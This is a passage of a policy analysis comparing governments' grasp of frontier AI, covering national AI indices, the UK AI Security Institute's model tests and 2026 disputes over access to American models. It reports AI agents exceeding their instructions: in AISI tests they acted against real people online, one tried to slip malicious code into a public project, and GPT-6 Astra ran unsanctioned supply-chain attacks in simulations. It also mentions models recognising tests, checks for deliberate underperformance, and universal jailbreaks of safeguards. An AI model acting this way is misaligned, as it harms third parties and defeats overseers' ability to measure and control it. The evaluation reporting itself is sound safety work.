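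According to the World Internet Conference (2025), its founders include China's national computer emergency response team. Under indicator 4.1, the assessors look for risk warnings on the websites of such teams, so a body whose output can raise China's rating helped create the organisation that issues it. Nothing suggests that the assessors inflated China's tiers, and they refused to rank countries, which would have been the most obvious way to favour one. It would still be good for someone outside China to rework the Chinese answers.

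In a July 2026 index, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai ranked 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, weighted equally. It gave credit for releasing open-weight models, for models that work in many languages, and for helping poorer countries with digital infrastructure. According to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), China came second to the United States overall and scored highest on inclusiveness. China releases many open-weight models and does a lot of infrastructure work abroad. An American or British team could just as easily choose criteria that suited its own country, so it makes sense to check what an index counts before looking at its rankings.

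### The general AI indices

Three older indices appear frequently in speeches and press releases about a country's standing in AI. People often treat them as measures of knowledge of frontier models, though none was designed for that.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition covers 195 governments, using 69 measurements in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* says the index aims to compare how well governments can adopt and govern AI. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* says the policy capacity group covers the quality of a country's AI policy, the resources to carry it out, and participation in international agreements. Egypt scored higher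 in that group than both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which suggests that a well-drafted strategy can raise a country's score considerably.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares the AI industries and research of 36 countries. The 2024 edition used 42 indicators in eight groups, including research, private investment, education, public opinion and infrastructure. Research and the economy together carried just over half the weight (28.57% and 22.86%), according to Middle East AI News' *UAE ranks 5th in new HAI global AI Index*. The 2025 edition has fewer indicators and uses data up to 2024, according to the update notes in Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues' *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024*. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026.

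The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 economies on how ready they are to absorb AI. It combines measures of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour-market policy, innovation, and regulation. The widely quoted figures use data from 2023, so they don't reflect anything governments have learned about AI since then.

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, compares the three indices, using the 2024 Stanford and Oxford editions. The table combines those ranks with later ones reported by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, and regional scores from the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. Ranges are derived from a country's score and the ranks of its neighbours.

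| Country | Oxford 2024 | Oxford 2025 | Stanford 2024 | IMF (2023 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| France | 4 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| China | 23 | – | 2 | 30 |
| India | 46 | – | 4 | 71 |
| United Arab Emirates | 13–15 | 23 | 5 | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 15–22 | 15 | Below the UAE | – |
| Israel | 14–21 | 24–53 | – | – |

The range for Israel in 2025 is the least certain entry. *Qatar emerges as MENA AI leader in global Government Readiness Index 2025* (Bolorunduro, 2025) puts Qatar 54th in the world and fifth in its region. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt are three of the four countries above it. Israel, which Oxford Insights placed in the same region a year earlier, is the most likely fourth.

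India ranks anywhere from 4th to 71st, depending on the index. A large country with many researchers and start-ups scores well on Stanford's indicators, while a country where much of the population lacks good internet access or schooling scores poorly on the IMF's. Both may be fair about India, but neither helps in judging whether officials in Delhi understand what the newest models can do.

Rankings can also change sharply between editions. Singapore came second in the Oxford index of 2024 and was outside the top five a year later. The UAE dropped about ten places. Saudi Arabia climbed to 15th although its score fell from 72.36 to 69.79. No government's grasp of AI changes that much in twelve months, and the main reason is surely that Oxford Insights had redesigned its method. In Stanford's 2025 edition, India rose to third although its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59, according to MIT Sloan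 Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness* (2026). Britain, third the year before with 27.21, fell behind India. Stanford had trimmed its indicators between the two editions, so it would be rash to conclude that Britain had got worse at anything.

Haag warns that the choice of weights and indicators can hide what matters and penalize countries with unusual strategies. A more basic problem is that a country can rank highly without its officials understanding frontier AI, and better weights would not fix this. In Oxford's 2025 ranking, the Netherlands came fourth and Germany fifth, although neither had an institute for testing frontier models at the time. They ranked highly because of other strengths, such as capable civil services, good data and widespread digital services, so the ranking provides almost no evidence of how well their officials understood frontier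 AI.

These comparisons also often use labour-market figures, which are no better as a guide. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) reported that 4.69% of job advertisements in Singapore asked for AI skills in 2025. Poland came second, followed by the UAE at 2.87%, the United States at 2.6% and Britain at 1.9%. Such figures do not measure knowledge of the frontier, since they place the United States, where most frontier models are built, behind Poland, and put Britain last of the five even though its government has the best-known testing institute outside the United States.

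A high rank in the indices is decent evidence that a country is rich and has plenty of engineers and a working civil service. A state with these advantages can become well informed about frontier AI quickly once it decides to, but a high rank is much weaker evidence that the government has used them to do so.

The rankings also give governments an incentive to publish documents. In December 2025 the Saudi Gazette (2025) called Oxford's index one of the world's leading benchmarks for decision-making. A ministry that believes this will work on whatever the index counts. It can issue a strategy or join an international declaration within months, while recruiting people who can test a frontier model takes longer and does less to raise its rank.

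### The Gulf states and Israel

The gap between a high rank and actual knowledge is hardest to judge in the Gulf, where governments have spent heavily on AI and publish a lot about their success.

The UAE ranked fifth in Stanford's 2024 edition, above France, South Korea and Germany. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* linked the result to heavy spending on research bodies such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models. The share of AI specialists among the UAE's workers rose by 121% between 2019 and 2025, the largest increase in the sample, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. In 2025, only Luxembourg ranked above the UAE for net inflow of AI professionals.

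The institute is probably the most useful of these assets. Staff who have trained a large model can explain to a minister why a rival's results are plausible or suspicious, even if their own models are some way behind. Newly arrived engineers are less help unless somebody in government asks them questions. Most came to build products, and engineers who build on a foreign model usually see the version released to customers, with its safeguards on.

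Saudi Arabia came seventh in the world for governance and ninth for public-sector adoption in Oxford's 2025 index. *Saudi Arabia tops MENA in government AI readiness* (Ismail, 2025) attributes the result to national platforms that add computing power, support model development and speed up the use of AI in public services. Officials who use AI every day learn where it saves time and where it makes things up, and some will notice a new model's improvement before any formal report arrives. But they are unlikely to learn from daily use whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

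IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said in December 2025 that China ranked "number one" in AI preparedness among emerging markets, citing an internal assessment reported by the World Internet Conference. The IMF counts Saudi Arabia and the UAE as emerging markets, so that assessment places both behind China. Stanford's 2024 ranking also places them behind China, but Oxford's index of the same year places both ahead.

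Israel is a harder case because the rankings are of little help and the evidence they miss is important. Oxford Insights placed it between the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2024. Much of Israel's technical talent passes through military intelligence units, so secret knowledge is an especially large problem in scoring it. However, skill in intelligence work doesn't guarantee an understanding of frontier AI.

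The most useful evidence for Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be a published test of a foreign frontier model by an official body, detailed enough for other testers to check. None of the three was a founding member of the international network of testing institutes in 2024, but this is only a weak sign of poor understanding, since governments also join such groups for diplomatic reasons, and Kenya was a founding member. On the public record, the sensible rating for all three is "unknown", though the UAE is somewhat more likely than Saudi Arabia to have people close to government who understand how large models are made.

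## What Britain's tests of AI models have found

AISI has published detailed tests of foreign frontier models since November 2024, when it and its American counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These tests are better evidence of how well a government understands AI than budgets or index scores, because they directly show what at least one part of the British government knows.

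AISI has made only some of its work public. When Raconteur, a British business magazine, profiled the institute, AISI had evaluated 22 models but published detailed results for only two.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI can't test every model, and in 2024 it said that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best then available. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the main kinds of task it uses. Short tasks include biology questions and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Longer ones include writing instructions for a laboratory experiment. The most realistic cyber test is a range, a simulated network that the model has to work its way through without help.

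A model on its own only produces text, so testers then give it a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, run commands and keep track of a long job. They also set a limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In many cyber tests they switch off the developer's safeguards.

Some tasks are easy to score, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI uses other language models to grade open-ended answers, and has tried a few of the laboratory instructions in a real laboratory. Testers normally run each task several times, often ten, and average the results. If a model succeeds at four tasks in 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of attempts, its average is 45%, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Running each task a hundred times would barely reduce this error, because it comes mainly from the differences between tasks. Reducing it substantially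 would take more tasks, and AISI has few at the hardest level.

AISI compares the models' scores with human performance in two ways. In biology and chemistry, people with PhDs or equivalent experience answered the same questions, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports that models beat the biologists by up to 60%, which means the best model scored about 61%. In cyber security, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person or how much experience it would need. "Apprentice-level" tasks need one to three years in the field, and "expert-level" tasks need at least ten. Because these labels are judgements about difficulty, they are a weaker comparison than the scores of real biologists.

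AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the model and keeps a transcript. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other computers and a tool for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it released parts of the wider research software behind its evaluations.

Several national institutes use Inspect, but anyone can download it, so a full list of users probably doesn't exist. An institute abroad can use it to repeat a British test and check the result, but only if it also has the tasks. AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, so other governments can copy its methods more easily than they can reproduce its findings.

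### The baseline of December 2025

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on AISI's testing since November 2023, and the table gives its main measures of change.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
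| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% lower (2022) | Up to 60% higher (2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The self-replication result is less alarming than it sounds. AISI used 11 separate tasks, each a simplified part of what a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four only about 13% of the time, and in real life somebody might notice the attempt.

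AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a biology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.) The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models did help, but how much is uncertain. Models of the time still struggled to complete a common genetic design task from start to finish.

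The safeguard findings are probably the most useful to ministers. In every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Some companies had made such attacks much harder to find, but mostly for biological misuse. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so governments could not count on safeguards improving by themselves as models got better. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributed the rest mostly to how much effort companies made.

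AISI left out the names of the models, so readers can't tell which companies had the weak safeguards, though officials presumably can. It said it aimed to publish regular editions, but by late November 2026 it had not listed a second one. Instead, it has reported new results in separate posts, which show a clear public trend for cyber skills but nothing comparable for biology or autonomy since the first edition.

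### Cyber results in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because it rests on few tasks. By July, AISI's full set held 96 tasks, and the 70 it used for comparisons over time included only eight at expert level.

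Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with the equipment.

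*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, including the previously unsolved Cooling Tower. AISI then had to build harder ranges, because a test that models can already pass is a poor measure of the next model.

It built them in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. Unlike with The Last Ones, its designers reviewed the network's security and planted no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). To succeed, a model must therefore find a weakness the designers didn't intend to leave.

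AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

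| Results published | Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
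| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A perfect score in 12 runs is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage it about one time in 20. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier: AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is still striking because the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

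Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI also tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated the outside world, so the agent's actions could not reach real systems. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to the headline of Constantin (2026), it ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations.

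This result is harder to interpret than a score on a range. A model that treats the scenario as probably fictional may act with less restraint, so the rate in real use could be much lower. The comparison with older models is more reliable, provided they were about as likely to detect the simulation.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking a new open-weight model, finding an earlier closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, does this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

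On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The published gap of four to seven months therefore comes from two kinds of test, and open models seem to do relatively worse when they have to keep a long plan going. The difference is clearer for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

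Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may accept a weaker model.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It declines to predict whether they will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. If the gap stayed the same, they would match it between August and November 2026, but a sudden jump at the frontier may take longer to copy than steady progress.

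The study also shows that AISI can have results for months before publishing them. The earlier gap of six to ten months came from internal tests in 2025, which AISI made public only in July 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data about general ability. Officials could therefore see a more relevant figure than the published one for at least half a year.

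### How early and how accurate

AISI's results often reach the public after the developer's own. Stephenson Harwood, a London law firm, notes that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, so some officials knew about its abilities before Anthropic announced it. The public first heard about them from Anthropic. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. AISI published its range results for the model months later. For the public, AISI has been most useful as an independent check on what companies announce.

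Results from another tester, Irregular, support the trend. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of cyber challenges. On one set, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, but neither model solved any at the top level. Irregular and AISI both found GPT-6 Astra much better, but the improvement looks larger in AISI's result, which went from no successes to a perfect score. A single range is one long problem, and a moderate gain in skill can take a model from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. Irregular's results probably better show the size of the gain because its challenges vary in difficulty.

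AISI has been less accurate about the speed of progress. It measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate the time horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

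AISI was surprised again in December. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI had called the eight-month figure an upper bound on the doubling time and had warned against reading its report as a forecast. Still, ministers need some idea of what next year's models will do, and AISI's expectations have been too cautious each time. The institute knows a great deal about current models but has been much worse at judging how soon they will be outdated.

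Its July warning that defenders had only a short time to prepare fits some later evidence. Martin reported on 3 November that experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it partly blamed on cheap, capable open models (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

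However, the NCSC added that the attackers' tools gave them no new abilities and exploited only familiar weaknesses. The attacks had become faster and more numerous, but this doesn't show that frontier skills had already spread to open models. The government also didn't describe the rise until late November, though it had begun in September. Officials can learn what attackers could do by testing models, but they need reports from victims to find out about actual attacks.

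### Effects on government decisions

The NCSC's reaction to Zero Energy is the clearest case of a test result changing what another part of government did. On the day AISI published the result, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. The agency had helped design AISI's ranges, so it did not need a long briefing on what the result meant.

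Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the agency said organisations must reassess their resilience. This advice is not compulsory, and it is too early to know how many organisations have followed it. Small firms and hospitals may struggle to act on it.

AISI has had a direct route to the prime minister since at least December 2025, when its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government. AISI wrote its warning letter to Andy Burnham two days before it published the Zero Energy results, so it almost certainly knew them at the time. Burnham announced the Cabinet committee a day after the letter. The timing suggests that the letter may have prompted the committee, but such a committee takes time to arrange, and Burnham may have decided on it earlier.

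The link is weaker for the measures the government announced in October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes planned changes to legislation and a new incident response system. On the same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for more action on AI agents that exceed their instructions (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). AISI had seen agents do this in its own tests that summer, but several AI companies had seen it too, and the government might well have acted on the companies' reports alone.

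### The July incident and the pause

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that AISI had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases it was only narrowly avoided.

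Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of its 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 attempts. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Some had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by the intended route, but others misbehaved with correct instructions.

AISI had deliberately given the July agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it did not monitor live what they did with it. The agents therefore did not need to break out of an isolated system, and did not do so. AISI had published a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can.

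AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The admission is awkward because AISI's job is to tell the rest of government how quickly models are improving. By February its own trend estimates had roughly halved the doubling time, yet its laboratory still relied on older assumptions. Other ministries have less information and expertise, so they will probably be slower to adjust.

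AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a frank account within weeks. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. With these changes in place, AISI could resume most of its evaluations.

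For about two months, the British government had less of its best evidence about cyber risk. The fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra filled some of the gap and also checked for the behaviour that had caused the incident. But the range results for that model appeared only in December, perhaps partly because of the pause. A government that relies on one testing institute can lose much of its information about frontier models through a single accident.

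### What the tests miss

A test can more easily prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. A model that fails may be unable to do the task, or it may only have needed better tools or more tokens. In one experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, which raised the model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when its runs reached the token limit.

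The token limit affects scores, and AISI has found that raising it also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time assumed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the limit it used on the ranges. Ministers therefore need to know what token limit a doubling time assumes.

Models can also behave differently if they notice that they are in a test. AISI's staff saw this in a few cases when they searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were underperforming on purpose, though they found no such signs. In April 2026 an agent inside one of AISI's isolated test systems worked out which organisation it was in and who was operating it, even though staff had taken steps to prevent this. If models get better at recognising AISI, the institute that tests them most, its results will become less reliable.

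Other errors make models look more dangerous than they are. The ranges had no defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI said in April that it could not be sure Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It planned to add active defences to future ranges. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones but still had no security team.

The largest gap is in the subjects AISI covers. It concentrates on security, and its most detailed work in 2026 was on cyber attacks. It has done some good research on society. In a survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and an experiment found that people learned roughly as much about politics from chatbots as from internet searches. In February 2026 it also published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks. This is limited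 evidence for judging how AI will affect employment. A minister would learn far more from AISI's publications about the risk to companies' networks than about the risk to their employees' jobs.

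## Who was given access to American models in 2026

AISI could measure how well Claude Mythos Preview attacks a network only because Anthropic had given it access to the model. In 2026 several other governments also asked American developers for access, often to the same model, and got very different answers. Comparing those answers shows which governments could examine frontier models and how soon.

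Access is a rough test of how well a government understands frontier AI, because governments were asking for two different things. AISI gets models to evaluate them. Most other governments wanted to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. An agency that scans its own systems with a new model learns something about the model's skill, but it can't tell how much better the model is than last year's unless it has run both.

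### April: Britain and the rest of Europe

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the general public. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, 12 American technology companies formed Glasswing's inner circle, and about 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received the model. AISI had already tested it, and published an assessment the following Monday. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute had acted on its findings.

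The news outlet Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the BSI some insight into how the Mythos model worked, but the agency could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The EU AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

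Silence is weak evidence that an agency had not tested the model, since cyber agencies often have reasons to keep quiet. Still, an agency that had tested it could easily have said so to reassure an anxious public, and none of the eight did.

The EU's legal powers were little help. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the Act's binding duties did not apply because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. The Commission could have argued otherwise, because EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a product or service it provides in the EU. But the Commission would have had to win that argument, and it could not enforce the rules until August anyway.

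That spring, The Logic reported that no Canadian department or company was on the access list either. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had met Anthropic but would not say whether he had asked for access to the model.

### May and early June: access by negotiation

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the European Commission had been trying for weeks to get access and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. The company was not entirely free to agree, because the White House opposed wider access on security grounds.

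OpenAI was more forthcoming. It was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses, and it promised security briefings from its engineers. Members of the European Parliament complained that the Mythos episode showed how much Europe depended on decisions made elsewhere. They were right, but EU officials did have access to one of the two leading American systems for cyber work.

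Japan got further by going through its finance ministry. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, raised the matter with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, when he visited Tokyo in May. He said access would take about two weeks. On 2 June, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had Mythos Preview (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). They already had GPT-5.5, which she said had similar capabilities.

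In the transcript, Katayama would not name the institutions, said the government had paid nothing, and treated the start of actual work as "a separate matter" from getting access. Few Japanese companies can do such testing in-house, so outside specialists would do most of it. Contractors may therefore hold much of what Japan learned about the model.

On the same day, Solomon confirmed that Canada's government had joined Glasswing and could use Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The dates coincided because Anthropic had just enlarged the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements.

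Anthropic chose these members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a tool for fixing software, but it has little to do with which governments most need to understand AI. A power company could easily qualify even if its country's ministers knew nothing about frontier models.

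In early June Anthropic also offered access to the EU, and ENISA was due to join. The offer lasted only a few days.

### The June export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. AISI had spent part of the weeks before the release attacking Fable 5's safeguards, alongside the American government and private testers.

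Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the department required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. The department had published no such rule for the industry. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

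The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other testers could check it, since most of the models Anthropic named were already on sale.

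The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

The end of the order did not return foreign governments that wanted Mythos 5 to their earlier position. Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over access for its international partners. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that ENISA, which had been invited before the order, learned in June that it would not get access after all. Some early users of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, both American, kept their access throughout.

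It is not publicly known whether Japan and Canada kept their access. They may well have, because the order named only the two newer models and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

Britain lost less than ENISA because its testers had already learned about the safeguards in May. An export order can stop a government from running a model, but the government keeps what it learned from earlier tests. AISI also had Mythos 5 by late July, when agents running on it misbehaved in the institute's own tests, while ENISA waited until September for access.

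OpenAI came under similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Foreign governments therefore could not avoid the restrictions by switching to another American supplier.

The episode also brought Anthropic closer to the US government. The company promised US agencies, but no other government, more early access to important new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power.

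### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration.

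The loss was limited because British testers could still have used Fable 5.1, which went on general sale. Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, describes Mythos 5.1 as "the same model" as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block many of the cyber and biological tasks that AISI most wants to measure, so testing it on those subjects mostly shows how well the safeguards work.

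On 10 September the European Commission said that ENISA could use Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had promised access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not have Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.1.

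On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

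That description is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, before the model's public release. Perhaps American testers had gone first and finished in time. The request was for a delay, so its effect depended on how long the American review took. Under the June executive order, companies could submit a model up to 30 days before general release. If American agencies used all 30 days, AISI could start testing only once the model was public.

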